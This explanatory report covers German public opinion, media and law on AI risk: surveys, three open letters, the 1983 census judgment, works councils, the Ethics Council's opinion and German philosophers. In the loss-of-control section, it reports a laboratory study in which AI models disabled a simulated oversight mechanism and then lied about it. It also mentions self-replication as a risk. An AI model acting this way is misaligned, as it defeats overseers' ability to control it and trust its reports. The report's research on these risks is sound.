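# German public opinion and media framing of AI risk

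## Background: the warnings, the German setting and the views in dispute

In a November survey by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, just under half of respondents feared that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity (*Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit*, 2026). The best-known warnings that it could do so have come from North America, while Germany's public debate about AI has a reputation for focusing on data protection, working life and ethics.

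The reputation and the survey results may be easier to reconcile than they look. The reputation might rest on a handful of newspapers, or on the years before the chatbot ChatGPT set off the AI boom at the end of 2022. A survey can bring out a fear that hardly anyone would have mentioned unasked, because the question names it (a "prompted question"). Both therefore need checking, which takes some vocabulary and some knowledge of who speaks in the German debate.

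### The terms

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Humanity would lose control in this sense if people lived on but AI systems ran the armies and the economy and no human majority could ever overrule them. A war that killed millions would not meet the definition if the survivors could rebuild and choose their own course again.

The German word *Existenz* can be misread in this debate because it also means livelihood. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) reported in September that one company in three saw its *Existenz* threatened by AI, but the companies meant their own commercial survival, not humanity's.

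Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or switch off AI systems that act against their wishes. Official definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit in Britain, counts only cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union sets a lower threshold in its code of practice for general-purpose models, which accompanies the AI Act, the EU's 2024 AI law. The code covers the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). A developer who could not reliably stop a single model would meet the EU's definition but might be far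 from meeting the report's.

In a laboratory example of the behaviour at issue, researchers gave AI models a goal and told them to reach it "at all costs". Some models then disabled an oversight mechanism and made false statements about having done so. The mechanism was simulated, so nobody lost control of a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that the severe scenario would require three things at once: abilities good enough to defeat oversight, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system access to something that matters, such as an energy grid or cloud computing. Experts who find the scenario implausible tend to deny that AI will have such abilities, or they expect monitoring to catch the behaviour in time. Others consider human extinction a plausible outcome. In February 2026 the assessment judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. That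 judgement will date quickly, because the assessment also found that the length of task AI agents can handle on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Loss of control and existential risk overlap but are different. People might lose control of an AI system that runs a payment network, which would do great damage, but humanity would survive. A group could also threaten everyone by using an AI system to design a pandemic, even if the group kept full control of that system.

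Present harms are the damage AI already does or could soon do, such as surveillance, discrimination, disinformation and job loss. Criminals, for example, use AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images of real people. Bengio and colleagues regard such cases as well documented, although nobody has good figures on how common they are. They narrowed the 2026 edition of their report, the most prominent international assessment of AI risk, to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It keeps a section on the labour market, which would interest trade unionists, but drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. A German data protection officer would therefore find little in it on privacy.

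The last term is framing. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition, in which framing a subject means selecting some aspects of it and making them stand out, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. Suppose an AI system in a hospital copies patient files that nobody had authorised it to open. Two journalists could frame this differently and both be accurate in every detail. One writes about a breach of privacy by a careless hospital and asks what fine the authorities will impose. The other writes about a machine that went beyond its instructions, blames a training process its makers do not fully understand, and asks whether anyone should sell such systems at all.

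### Three warnings

Three public appeals gave the international argument its fixed points. People often run them together, but their signatories asked for different things.

The earliest of these warnings is the pause letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors; failing that, governments should impose a moratorium. The institute's page is dated 22 March and now shows 31,810 signatures. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent supporters, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice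 from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded.

Most of the dispute over the letter concerned its reasons, which are more mixed than its reputation suggests. The word "extinction" does not appear in the text. The letter makes its argument through four rhetorical questions. The first two concern propaganda and the automation of jobs, and the last two concern "nonhuman minds" that might replace people and "loss of control of our civilization". The footnotes cite both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a standard reference for critics of present harms, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a standard reference for existential risk. The demands included watermarks for synthetic content, liability for damage and new regulatory authorities. A German consumer advocate could have supported many of these without believing that machines might escape human control. The Future of Life Institute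 did not want to stop all AI development, and said in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the call did not apply to other research or to systems already on the market. The institute offered the letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not in German.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released what became the best-known extinction warning. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* urges the world to make reducing the danger of human extinction from AI a priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, does not explain how extinction would come about and proposes no measures. The organisers kept it short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to show how many experts shared that concern.

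The statement owed much of its influence to the people who signed it. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build the systems in question. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders of Meta did not sign. The release also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, but this point was not in the statement itself, which far more people will have read.

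The third appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, went furthest. Published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will happen safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's launch release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The pause letter had a time limit, whereas this ban would last until someone could show that both conditions were met. The statement's introductory note lists extinction last among the grounds for the ban, after economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom and dignity, and dangers to national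 security.

By late 2026 the call to ban the development of superintelligence had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Its supporters were, as a group, less technical than those in 2023. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined this time by Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former security adviser Susan Rice and the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also lists researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

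### Who informs the Germans, and who asks them

American organisations started all three appeals, so most people in Germany will have met them as foreign news. Two public broadcasters, ARD and ZDF, dominate that news together with many private, mostly regional outlets. A reformed state treaty has required both broadcasters to save money since December 2025 and limits the text they may publish online. The Reuters Institute's *Germany* (2026) puts trust in news at 46 percent, compared with an average of 37 percent across the 48 countries and regions in its survey. ARD's evening news, the regional and local papers and ZDF's news programme rank highest among the established brands, according to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing*. The Hans-Bredow-Institut (2026) discloses that ARD and ZDF help support this research, though that is no reason to doubt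 the figures.

The national papers reach fewer people than their standing abroad suggests. Publishers sold about 10.1 million newspaper copies a day at the end of 2025, Sunday editions included. The tabloid *Bild* had 253,000 digital subscriptions, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) 139,000 and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* 105,000. The FAZ and the *Süddeutsche* also matter here because of their feuilleton, the culture section, which in Germany prints long essays on public questions as well as book and theatre reviews. Much of the intellectual argument over technology takes place there. The people who run it come largely from the humanities. Frank Schirrmacher, who joined the FAZ's feuilleton in 1985 and was a co-publisher of the paper from 1994 until 2014, had written a doctoral thesis on Kafka. The essays may therefore deal more with whether machines can think than with whether anyone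 can switch them off. They are good evidence of what German intellectuals argue about, but rather weak evidence of what most Germans read.

Nearly every German newspaper has carried reports from the news agency dpa. According to the News Media Coalition, media companies own dpa, none may hold more than 1.5 percent, and governments may buy its service but not its shares. Shared agency reports affect content analysis, the systematic counting of topics or judgements in a set of texts. If forty regional papers print the same dpa report on an extinction warning, a researcher who counts articles finds forty, though perhaps only one journalist decided how to tell the story.

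Polls on AI come from organisations with quite different stakes in the results. Broadcasters want results that make news. The private channels RTL and ntv had the polling company Forsa ask about AI and democracy in September 2026, and FinanzNachrichten.de's *Umfrage* (2026) reported that a large majority saw a danger in possible misuse. Bitkom represents companies that sell digital technology, and its surveys regularly contain good news about adoption. It is unlikely to have sought out its figure on extinction, which is unwelcome to its members. The TÜV Association represents Germany's technical inspection companies, which would gain business if the law required independent testing of AI. Academies such as acatech, the national academy of science and engineering, have less commercial interest in the results, but they still have some stake because their members develop technology and advise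 governments on it.

Advocacy groups commission polls too. KIRA, a Berlin think tank on AI risks, surveyed 2,500 adults in April 2023. *Little Trust in the State when it Comes to AI Regulation*, published by the Bavarian research institute bidt, summarised the results. KIRA belongs to the international safety community. One of its staff was a core writer of the assessment by Bengio and colleagues, and another advised Bengio on it. The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans with its call for a ban, and 64 percent of respondents wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree that it is safe.

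An interest of this sort affects which questions get asked and when, though it does not make the results false. KIRA's interviews took place within weeks of the pause letter. In a September 2026 poll, a large majority of Germans supported slowing AI development, but the poll followed a new round of warnings, according to *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), a report by the Protestant news agency epd. Polls taken at such moments may measure reactions to the news as much as settled opinion.

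### Four views and where they part

People who put data protection and work first see the danger in what companies, employers and public authorities already do with people's data and jobs. They want to see Germany's existing safeguards used. The main ones are the constitutional right to decide how one's personal data is used (informational self-determination) and works councils, elected employee bodies with a legal say over technology at work.

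Those who put ethics and human responsibility first doubt that a machine thinks, and deny that it can be held responsible for anything. They fear that people will leave judgements about patients, pupils or defendants to a program and then disclaim responsibility for the result.

People who see loss of control as the main AI risk believe that developers are building systems they cannot reliably steer. They concede that nobody knows how likely a failure is, but they want preparation now because a failure of a sufficiently capable system might be impossible to undo.

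The opportunity-first camp, whose most prominent voice is Bitkom, thinks the more likely harm is that Germany will use AI too little and too late. It can cite Bitkom's finding that 57 percent of companies now use AI, almost three times the share two years earlier, and that most of these companies become more competitive.

The borders between these camps are less tidy than the labels. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, distinguish AI systems that actively undermine human control from a "passive" variety, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that control slips away without any machine resisting. That is close to what German ethicists worry about, in other words and without the extinction. Where the camps do part, they part on questions like these:

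- Could AI systems acquire the abilities and tendencies that loss of control requires, and would anyone notice in time?
- Do half of Germans carry a fear of extinction around with them, or do they assent to it when a pollster brings it up?
- Have German media and intellectuals passed over extinction, or treated it and found it unconvincing?
- Does talk of extinction draw attention and political effort away from present harms?
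- Do existing rules on data, products and the workplace reach the most capable models, or do these need rules of their own, perhaps even a halt?
- How much growth would caution cost, and would Germany's caution change anything about systems that other countries build?

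## The case for putting data protection and work first

Of the four camps, the people who put data protection and work first have the most support in law. They argue that harms that can be shown, with victims who can be named and a court or authority that can act, deserve attention before harms nobody has yet seen. An applicant rejected because of a faulty program can sue, and an employee whose manager reads her chat logs can go to the works council. Nobody can do the same for the victims of a future machine, because nobody knows who they will be or what it will have done to them.

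This argument assumes only that officials' time and public attention are limited, and that they are better spent where one can check whether the effort worked. Someone who thinks extinction is possible can still accept it. In its strongest form, the argument adds that a state that cannot get one American company to explain what it does with people's data will hardly manage to supervise something far more capable, so the dull work has to come first even for those who worry about the distant danger. At a May 2023 hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee, the Amsterdam law professor Natali Helberger made the related point that many worries about AI echo earlier debates, such as the one over social media, and that legislators should not wait until the models have grown too big to regulate (*Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung*, 2023).

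### The census judgment

Data protection gained constitutional rank in Germany through a court case about a census. A 1982 act ordered a count of people, jobs, homes and workplaces for spring 1983. Everyone had to answer or face a fine, and the questions covered religion, main source of income and the journey to work. The act also let officials use the answers to correct the civil registers and pass data without names to other public bodies. Citizens challenged the act directly in the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in December 1983.

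The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, had no article on data. According to an explanatory note in freiheitsfoo's *Census Act, BVerfGE 65, 1* (2013), the judges therefore relied on the broader right to develop one's personality freely (Article 2) and linked it to human dignity (Article 1). Earlier decisions had already combined the two articles into a "general right of personality".

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* recognised a new constitutional right, informational self-determination, which protects people against the unlimited collection, storage, use and sharing of their data. The court reasoned that people who decide freely how to live must in principle be able to decide what to reveal about their lives. Officials once had to compile files by hand, but a computer could keep the same details indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and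 combine them with other records into a nearly complete profile. The person concerned would have little control over the profile's accuracy or use. The court argued that people change their behaviour when they cannot tell what others know about them. For example, someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may stay at home. In the court's view, this harms both the person and democracy, which needs citizens who take part.

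The state may restrict this right for an overriding public interest if a clear and proportionate statute allows it. When the state compels people to hand over personal data, it must normally state the purpose precisely and in advance, keep to that purpose and collect no more than it needs. Because citizens cannot see how machines process their data, the court also called for independent data protection officers. It upheld most of the census but struck down the clauses on correcting the registers and passing data to other authorities, because they let the state use data collected for statistics for administration.

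The judgment concerned the state, but data protection laws, now mainly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), put comparable duties on companies. General-purpose AI models are hard to reconcile with those duties. The court held that with automatic data processing no item of data is insignificant any more, because its significance depends on what it can be combined with. Language models are trained on huge collections of text that mention millions of private individuals. It is also hard to state in advance the purpose of a model that, as Helberger told the committee, nobody built for a particular purpose. The court did allow an exception for statistics, whose later uses nobody can list in advance, but required strict confidentiality and anonymity as early as possible.

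The judgment supports the "proven harm first" argument less neatly than its admirers may assume. The 1983 census had not taken place, so no authority had misused its data. The court acted against a danger that it inferred from what computers could do and how people would probably react, and it wanted independent officers partly for "preventive legal protection". German data protection therefore began as a precaution, and anyone who accepts that reasoning cannot dismiss a danger merely because it has no victims yet. They can still fairly demand an account of how the harm would occur that is as clear as the one the court gave in 1983.

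### Ten weeks in spring 2023

ChatGPT became a test of this tradition just as the warnings from North America arrived. According to a Bundestag paper, the service leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment details on 20 March 2023. The American broadcaster VOA reported that OpenAI had told one customer that names, billing addresses and the last four digits of credit cards were exposed for nine hours. The pause letter is dated two days after the leak. On 31 March OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy because the Italian data protection authority had temporarily banned it. The authority cited the leak and the lack of age checks.

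The following Monday, the federal data protection commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that Germany could in principle do the same. He announced no plan to do so and pointed out that the decision lay with the states, whose authorities supervise private companies.

Arguably the closest German counterpart to the pause letter also appeared in April, with three signatories instead of thousands. *Offener Brief an das US-Unternehmen Open AI als Entwickler des Textroboters ChatGPT* (Brink, Schwartmann and Voss, 2023) was signed by a former state data protection commissioner, the chairman of a data protection association and a conservative member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act. They called the Italian block premature because the authorities did not yet have a clear picture of the product and should not act on guesswork. Rather than a halt, they wanted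 OpenAI to explain which data it had trained the model on, which parameters had guided its programming, what happened to the text people entered, and who was liable for false answers. They argued that people needed this information to check the bot's results and reject them if necessary, which they called the basis of *Beherrschbarkeit* (controllability). They meant control over a product and its answers, whereas the pause letter had warned of losing control of civilisation.

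The authorities took the same position. By 11 April, less than three weeks after the date on the pause letter, North Rhine-Westphalia's commissioner was referring to a coordinated German investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Hesse opened its own inquiry on 13 April. A day later, Thuringia's commissioner, Lutz Hasse, said in a press release that the rule of law required the authorities to get the facts from OpenAI before judging (TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023)). Several states then sent the company a questionnaire, which Schleswig-Holstein published on 19 April. In its version, Hesse asked on what legal basis OpenAI processed personal data, how it checked ages, whether the parents of users under 16 had consented, and whether it used data for profiling or advertising, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Hessian Data Protection Authority order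 requesting OpenAI ChatGPT's information*. OpenAI had until 11 June to reply. Marit Hansen, Schleswig-Holstein's commissioner, told AFP that the authorities wanted to know "if the data protection risks are under control" (AFP's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT* (2023)).

Italy had meanwhile set conditions for lifting its ban, which DW lists as more openness about data processing, users' permission for any use of their data in further development, and a filter for minors. On 2 May, eight days after Hansen spoke to AFP, officials in the same state's government proposed approving ChatGPT for use in the administration. The Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Zulässigkeit des Einsatzes von textbasierten Dialogsystemen unter Nutzung maschinellen Lernens* (2023) classed the chatbot as an assistance system and attached organisational conditions to its use. One state body was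 thus questioning the company while another was preparing to use its product, and neither saw a reason to stop the technology.

The parliamentary hearing where Helberger spoke took place on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement. None of the ten opening statements mentioned extinction. The law professor Philipp Hacker began his list of the most important risks with data protection and data quality, followed by transparency, discrimination, sustainability, and fake news and hate speech. Ulrich Kelber had asked ChatGPT for his own biography, and the result was almost entirely invented. It described Kelber, a computer scientist, as a lawyer who had been a university assistant. He found it ridiculous, but asked what would happen if an employer, a landlord or an insurer relied on such a text.

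The pause letter was about systems that nobody had yet trained, while the German inquiries dealt only with a system already on the market. The German authorities wrote to one company, cited articles of a law and set a deadline, so their approach was much more precise. It is less clear that it got results, and "harms that the law can reach" is a fair description of these cases only if the law is allowed a good deal of time. OpenAI's answers raised new questions, and in October 2023 Rhineland-Palatinate's commissioner sent 79 more (IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023)), mainly on whether OpenAI processed personal data lawfully, especially sensitive data such as health information. In June 2024 a member of Hesse's parliament asked how the state government assessed OpenAI's replies, and the interior minister answered that only the independent commissioner could examine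 them (Hessischer Landtag's *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (2024)). That answer, issued sixteen months after the first questionnaire, mentioned no finding against OpenAI and no penalty, and ChatGPT had been available in Germany throughout.

### What works councils can do

German employees have an older safeguard. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Parliament adopted the provision in 1972, eleven years before the census judgment. The courts have read it broadly, applying it to any equipment capable of monitoring people, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. It therefore covers almost any software that records who did what and when. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral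 chair makes a binding decision.

In 2021 the Works Council Modernisation Act added three rules on AI:

- When a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law treats an outside expert as necessary. Before that the employer could dispute the need, though the two sides still have to settle who the expert is and what the advice will cost.
- An employer who plans work processes that involve AI must inform the works council in good time.
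- Guidelines for selecting people to hire, transfer or dismiss need the works council's consent even if an AI system draws them up.

These rights do not give employees a veto over AI as such. They exist only where employees have elected a works council, and most private-sector employees do not have one.

The DGB, the federation of Germany's large unions, has long called for a separate law on employee data and published its own draft in 2022. In its 2020 guidelines, the services union ver.di asked for employees to be involved in AI projects from the start. The federal government drafted an employee data law in October 2024, but the coalition broke up a month later, before parliament could pass it.

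The research foundation of IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, made a more recent statement in its preface to *Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs* (Grittmann, Brink and Kann, 2025), a study of media coverage written for the foundation. The foundation sets aside "dystopian catastrophe scenarios" in half a sentence, then argues that AI does not develop like a force of nature, because a society can decide whether to promote, slow or redirect it. It expects greater inequality, upheaval on the labour market, discrimination and undemocratic concentrations of power if questions of justice are ignored. The last of these is closer to the concerns of the international safety community than the dismissive opening suggests.

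Job loss is the hardest of the harms on the foundation's list to show in advance. Christian Kellermann, a labour researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, told the May 2023 hearing that studies from 2013 had estimated that about half of jobs were replaceable, while newer ones projected that gains and losses would roughly balance. OpenAI's study found that language models would affect at least a tenth of the tasks of some 80 percent of American workers, and half the tasks of about 20 percent. But Kellermann mainly argued that all such estimates rest on databases that describe jobs too crudely and miss the unspoken knowledge people gain through experience. He was speaking of systems much weaker than today's, so the old figures are even less useful now. The work-first camp is therefore also asking for action based on forecasts. Its case is firmer on monitoring. Bitkom's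 *Die Menschen wollen KI* (2020) found that more people in Germany feared closer control of employees than feared job losses.

### An employer introduces an assistant

Suppose an insurer with 300 employees wants an AI assistant that drafts letters to customers and summarises claims files. Each employee would sign in with their own company account.

The insurer has to inform the works council during planning, early enough for objections to change the plan. The works council brings in its expert, who finds that the assistant stores every request with a name and a time. A manager could use the log to see who writes the most letters before lunch and who asks it for help with simple cases. The insurer says it has no such intention, but under section 87 it still needs the works council's agreement.

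Data protection law also applies, and it makes the insurer responsible for personal data in a system it did not build and cannot inspect. Brink and colleagues complained to OpenAI that companies using the software answer for it themselves but depend on facts that only the developer has. Kelber told the hearing that under data protection law all the responsibility falls on "the last in the food chain". In Aussiedlerbote's *Roßnagel calls for clear rules for the use of AI*, Hesse's commissioner, Alexander Roßnagel, said that companies should specify what the system is for, that employees should enter no personal data and ask only general questions, and that someone should check every result before using it. The insurer could follow this advice and use a public chatbot to draft standard letters. To summarise claims files, the other half of its plan, it would need to buy a system that kept the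 data under its control.

The choice of account also raises a data protection problem. Roßnagel recommends official accounts because they keep the AI company from analysing individual employees. But if each employee has an official account, the employer can analyse them instead. A shared account avoids both problems if enough people use it. With private accounts, the works council would have no say. The Hamburg labour court ruled in January 2024 that a works council could not stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts in a browser, since the employer could not see what they typed. Yet private accounts may give the AI company the most data about employees.

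The two sides will probably sign a works agreement. It might require the insurer to delete the logs after two weeks, never use them in appraisals and train everyone before the assistant is introduced. If the insurer switches the assistant on without an agreement, the works council can ask a labour court to stop it. If the insurer later wants the assistant to rank job applicants, it needs the works council's consent for new selection guidelines, and the AI Act treats such a use as high-risk. If the assistant saves so much time that the insurer cuts thirty jobs, the works council can negotiate and obtain compensation for those who leave, but it cannot prevent the cuts.

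### What this camp says about extinction warnings

Compared with that works agreement, the one-sentence statement of May 2023 looks vague, and nobody could check whether a government had complied with it. Vagueness is a fair criticism of the statement but a weaker objection to the wider argument, because others have since described loss of control in more detail.

A deeper objection, from the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter, is that talk of machines with aims of their own excuses the people who build them from responsibility. She told the May 2023 hearing that AI is "no alien" that lands on our planet and has to be begged to adopt our values. People make it, and every design decision expresses somebody's values, for instance when developers train face recognition only on white faces. The safety researchers agree that people make AI, but answer that building something does not guarantee understanding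 it. Because developers train AI instead of writing out its rules, the researchers worry that it may end up with behaviour that nobody decided on.

Critics also suspect that the warnings benefit large companies. Some of the people who signed the extinction statement run AI companies, and warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful. Rules adopted in response may help the same companies. Hacker warned at the hearing that part of the cost of compliance is fixed and too high for smaller European companies, though not for Google and Microsoft, and that Europe could end up with a duopoly. This is plausible, but it applies to any demanding rule on models, including the data governance rules Hacker wanted. A motive also doesn't show that a warning is false, and Bengio and Hinton run none of the companies in question.

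Finally, critics argue that warnings about catastrophic AI risk divert attention from data protection and work, a claim that experiments can test. The German inquiries do not support it, since the data protection authorities began them just after the pause letter and sent a second round of questions five months after the extinction statement. But the authorities have a legal duty to act, while parliaments and newsrooms do not and may be easier to distract.

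The strongest objection to this position is that laws on data and work do not address a system nobody can control. The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, and an AI system that designed a pathogen from biology papers might process none. A works agreement binds an employer in its own workplace but has no force in the Californian laboratory that developed the model. Sanctions also work only if someone is able to comply with them. Even the Italian ban, the toughest step any European authority took that spring, worked because OpenAI itself switched the service off for Italian users. A fine or an order to delete data would achieve nothing against a system that its own developer could no longer correct.

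Defenders of the data-and-work view can answer that supervisors of any kind will need what the German authorities demanded in 2023: access to the facts about a model and the power to take it off the market. Catelijne Muller, president of the AI policy organisation ALLAI, went further at the hearing. Muller spoke mostly about manipulation, bias and disinformation, but also listed unexpected behaviour such as self-replication among the risks. Some developers say the requirements are technically impossible to meet. Muller replied that if nobody could build a car with brakes, we would give up the car, not the brakes, and said society could wait until the systems were better and the rules were in place. The signatories of the pause letter wanted much the same, though Muller did not mention extinction.

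## The case from ethics: responsibility, dignity and doubts about thinking machines

German philosophers have written a great deal about which decisions people should keep for themselves even if a program could make them lawfully and well. Data protection law limits what an office may do with a person's file, and labour law obliges an employer to consult the works council, but neither settles this question. Most of the philosophers begin by asking what a person has that a machine lacks.

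### The Ethics Council's test

The most official answer comes from the German Ethics Council, an independent body of experts that advises government and parliament. The president of the Bundestag asked it for an opinion in October 2020. The council finished the full text, *Mensch und Maschine* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), on 20 March 2023, two days before the date on the pause letter. An official English summary, *Humans and Machines* (2023), followed.

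For every use of AI, the Council asks whether handing a task to software expands or reduces the ability of those involved to act and take responsibility for what they do. It calls this ability "authorship". The answer can differ from person to person, so a program might give a doctor more options but a patient fewer.

Child protection, one of the Deutscher Ethikrat's examples from public administration, shows how the test works. Suppose a youth welfare office buys software that estimates from past cases how likely it is that a child is in danger at home. A caseworker who used to rely on intuition can now check it against data, which widens her options. But the developers first had to decide which mistake is worse, missing a child in danger or taking a child from its family without cause, and the caseworker may never learn how they decided. The Council uses this choice to show that a statistical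 setting can be an ethical decision.

Her options may also shrink over time. People tend to trust a computer's result more readily than a colleague's (psychologists call this automation bias). A caseworker with too many files will be tempted to adopt the score, which will then determine the decision in practice, even though the software is officially only advisory. The German Ethics Council regards conversation with the parents as part of the help, so they also lose something if the office stops talking to them. The Council points to AMAS, an Austrian system that predicts unemployed people's job prospects, which critics accused of putting budget goals before the needs of the individual.

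The Council does not want to ban such software. In one of its nine recommendations for public administration, it asks authorities to examine whether officials should have to explain why they followed the software's advice. Normally, officials have to explain why they departed from a recommendation. Under such a rule, the caseworker would have to write down why she believed the score before she removed a child, which would use up some of the time the office had hoped to save.

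The Council is less strict on data protection than the camp that puts data and work first. It complains that very restrictive readings of the rules can keep useful AI out of hospitals. It also wants all relevant patients to have access to an AI application once careful studies have shown that it is better than conventional treatment.

The Deutscher Ethikrat's opinion deals with superintelligence in half a sentence. The Council writes that the terms "Artificial General Intelligence" and "Super-Intelligence" will play no role in what follows. A footnote explains the "singularity" as a possible point after which AI surpasses human intelligence in every respect and might go on developing itself uncontrolled. That is very close to loss of control, and the Council does not argue that it cannot happen. It had reasons to leave the subject out, since it had chosen to study medicine, schools, public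 communication and administration. Still, the opinion runs to about 400 pages and could have included a paragraph on why the question could wait.

The Council's definitions also make the problem harder to see. "Narrow" AI performs tasks in one area, "broad" AI works across several, and "strong" AI would have mental states, insight and emotions. A system that outperformed people at everything but felt nothing would therefore count only as broad, although it is the kind of system that worries safety researchers.

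### Digital humanism

Julian Nida-Rümelin, a Munich philosopher and former federal minister of state for culture, helped present the opinion for the working group that drafted it. He and the cultural scholar Nathalie Weidenfeld had published *Digitaler Humanismus* in 2018, a book directed against two mistakes: treating people as complicated machines and treating machines as persons. The Council's chapters on action and responsibility follow the same line. Their argument runs roughly like this:

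1. Someone is responsible for an action only if she did it on purpose and could weigh reasons for and against it.
2. Software has no purposes of its own and weighs no reasons.
3. Software therefore cannot be responsible for anything.
4. If people leave a decision entirely to software, it becomes unclear who is responsible, or nobody is.
5. People should therefore use software to support serious decisions and not to replace the person who makes them.

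The first premise rests on how people react to each other in everyday life. We resent an insult, but we forgive it if the other person regrets it, and we stop resenting it if we learn that they were ill or acted under duress. We do not forgive machines. The Deutscher Ethikrat argues that law and morality depend on these reactions, and that a society whose members saw each other only as objects to influence would no longer live a human life.

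The second premise is more contentious, even within the Council. According to a footnote, its members could not agree whether machines lack real understanding in principle or whether only present and foreseeable systems lack it. The Council therefore did not rule out thinking machines, although parts of the English summary sound more certain than the footnote.

Even if a program had weighed the reasons perfectly, parents who lose custody of a child would still need somebody who can explain the decision, correct it and, if necessary, lose her job over it.

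### Gabriel and Precht

Markus Gabriel, in *Could a Robot be Conscious?* (2021), answers the question in the title with "No". Gabriel teaches philosophy in Bonn and has written several popular books. The argument borrows from the philosophy of language:

1. Ancient Greeks could talk about water without knowing that it consists of H2O. People can likewise talk about consciousness without knowing what it consists of.
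2. Whatever people have meant by the word so far, in themselves and in other animals, had a biological basis.
3. Consciousness therefore has biological preconditions.
4. A robot made entirely of inanimate matter does not meet them, so it could not be conscious.

On this view, AI is not intelligent either, and only seems so because people project their own intelligence onto it. Gabriel compares a robot to a beach, since damaging it can wrong its owner but not the robot itself.

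The step from 2 to 3 is the weak one. Before the seventeenth century, only living things could do sums, yet calculation turned out not to need biology. Gabriel would answer that consciousness is different because we know it only by having it. But he concedes that nobody knows which natural processes go with it, so it is hard to be sure that silicon cannot support them. In *AI and Consciousness*, the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that conscious AI in the near future may be impossible but is not *obviously* impossible. He notes that Stanislas Dehaene, probably the leading advocate of what is probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, joined two colleagues in 2017 in arguing that a few fairly simple changes could make self-driving cars conscious.

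In his book *Der Sinn des Denkens*, Gabriel extends the claim from consciousness to thought, which he describes as a natural sense, like hearing or taste, that nobody can rebuild artificially. In *Wert und Mensch in der Ethik der KI*, a contribution to a Konrad Adenauer Foundation volume, he traces questions about the use of AI back to human beings as the source of all value. He argues that people have dignity above all because they make value judgements, and that a weapon that picked its own targets would treat them purely as objects, however accurate its aim.

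Richard David Precht, probably Germany's best-known popular philosopher, argues in *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* (2020) that what matters most in a life is the meaning a person finds in it, which is more than a sum of happy moments. In his view, a program can add up moments but cannot know what they mean to somebody. He says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Meaning of Life*, the English presentation of the book, that morality expresses our emotional ties to the world and so cannot be turned into code. Precht concludes that the law should forbid any "ethical programming" of machines, such as a rule in a car about whose life to spare in an accident.

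Precht (2020) wrote the preface to his book in April 2020, during the first pandemic lockdown, and opens the book with a panel discussion on whether the Earth can still be saved. The catastrophe that concerns him is ecological, and he sees the technology companies' pursuit of superintelligence as a misguided project in the middle of that crisis. Kirschfeld (2020) complained in *Das schiefe Bild des Richard David Precht*, published in the magazine *Cicero*, that the busy author had left himself little time for research.

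### From "no mind" to "no danger"

These texts support the claim that machines have no mind. People often conclude from this that machines pose no existential risk, though neither the Council nor Gabriel, in his 2021 paper, argues for that conclusion. It requires the assumption that only something with a mind can be dangerous on that scale. This is false as it stands, because viruses have no mind but can cause pandemics, which the extinction statement of May 2023 listed alongside AI.

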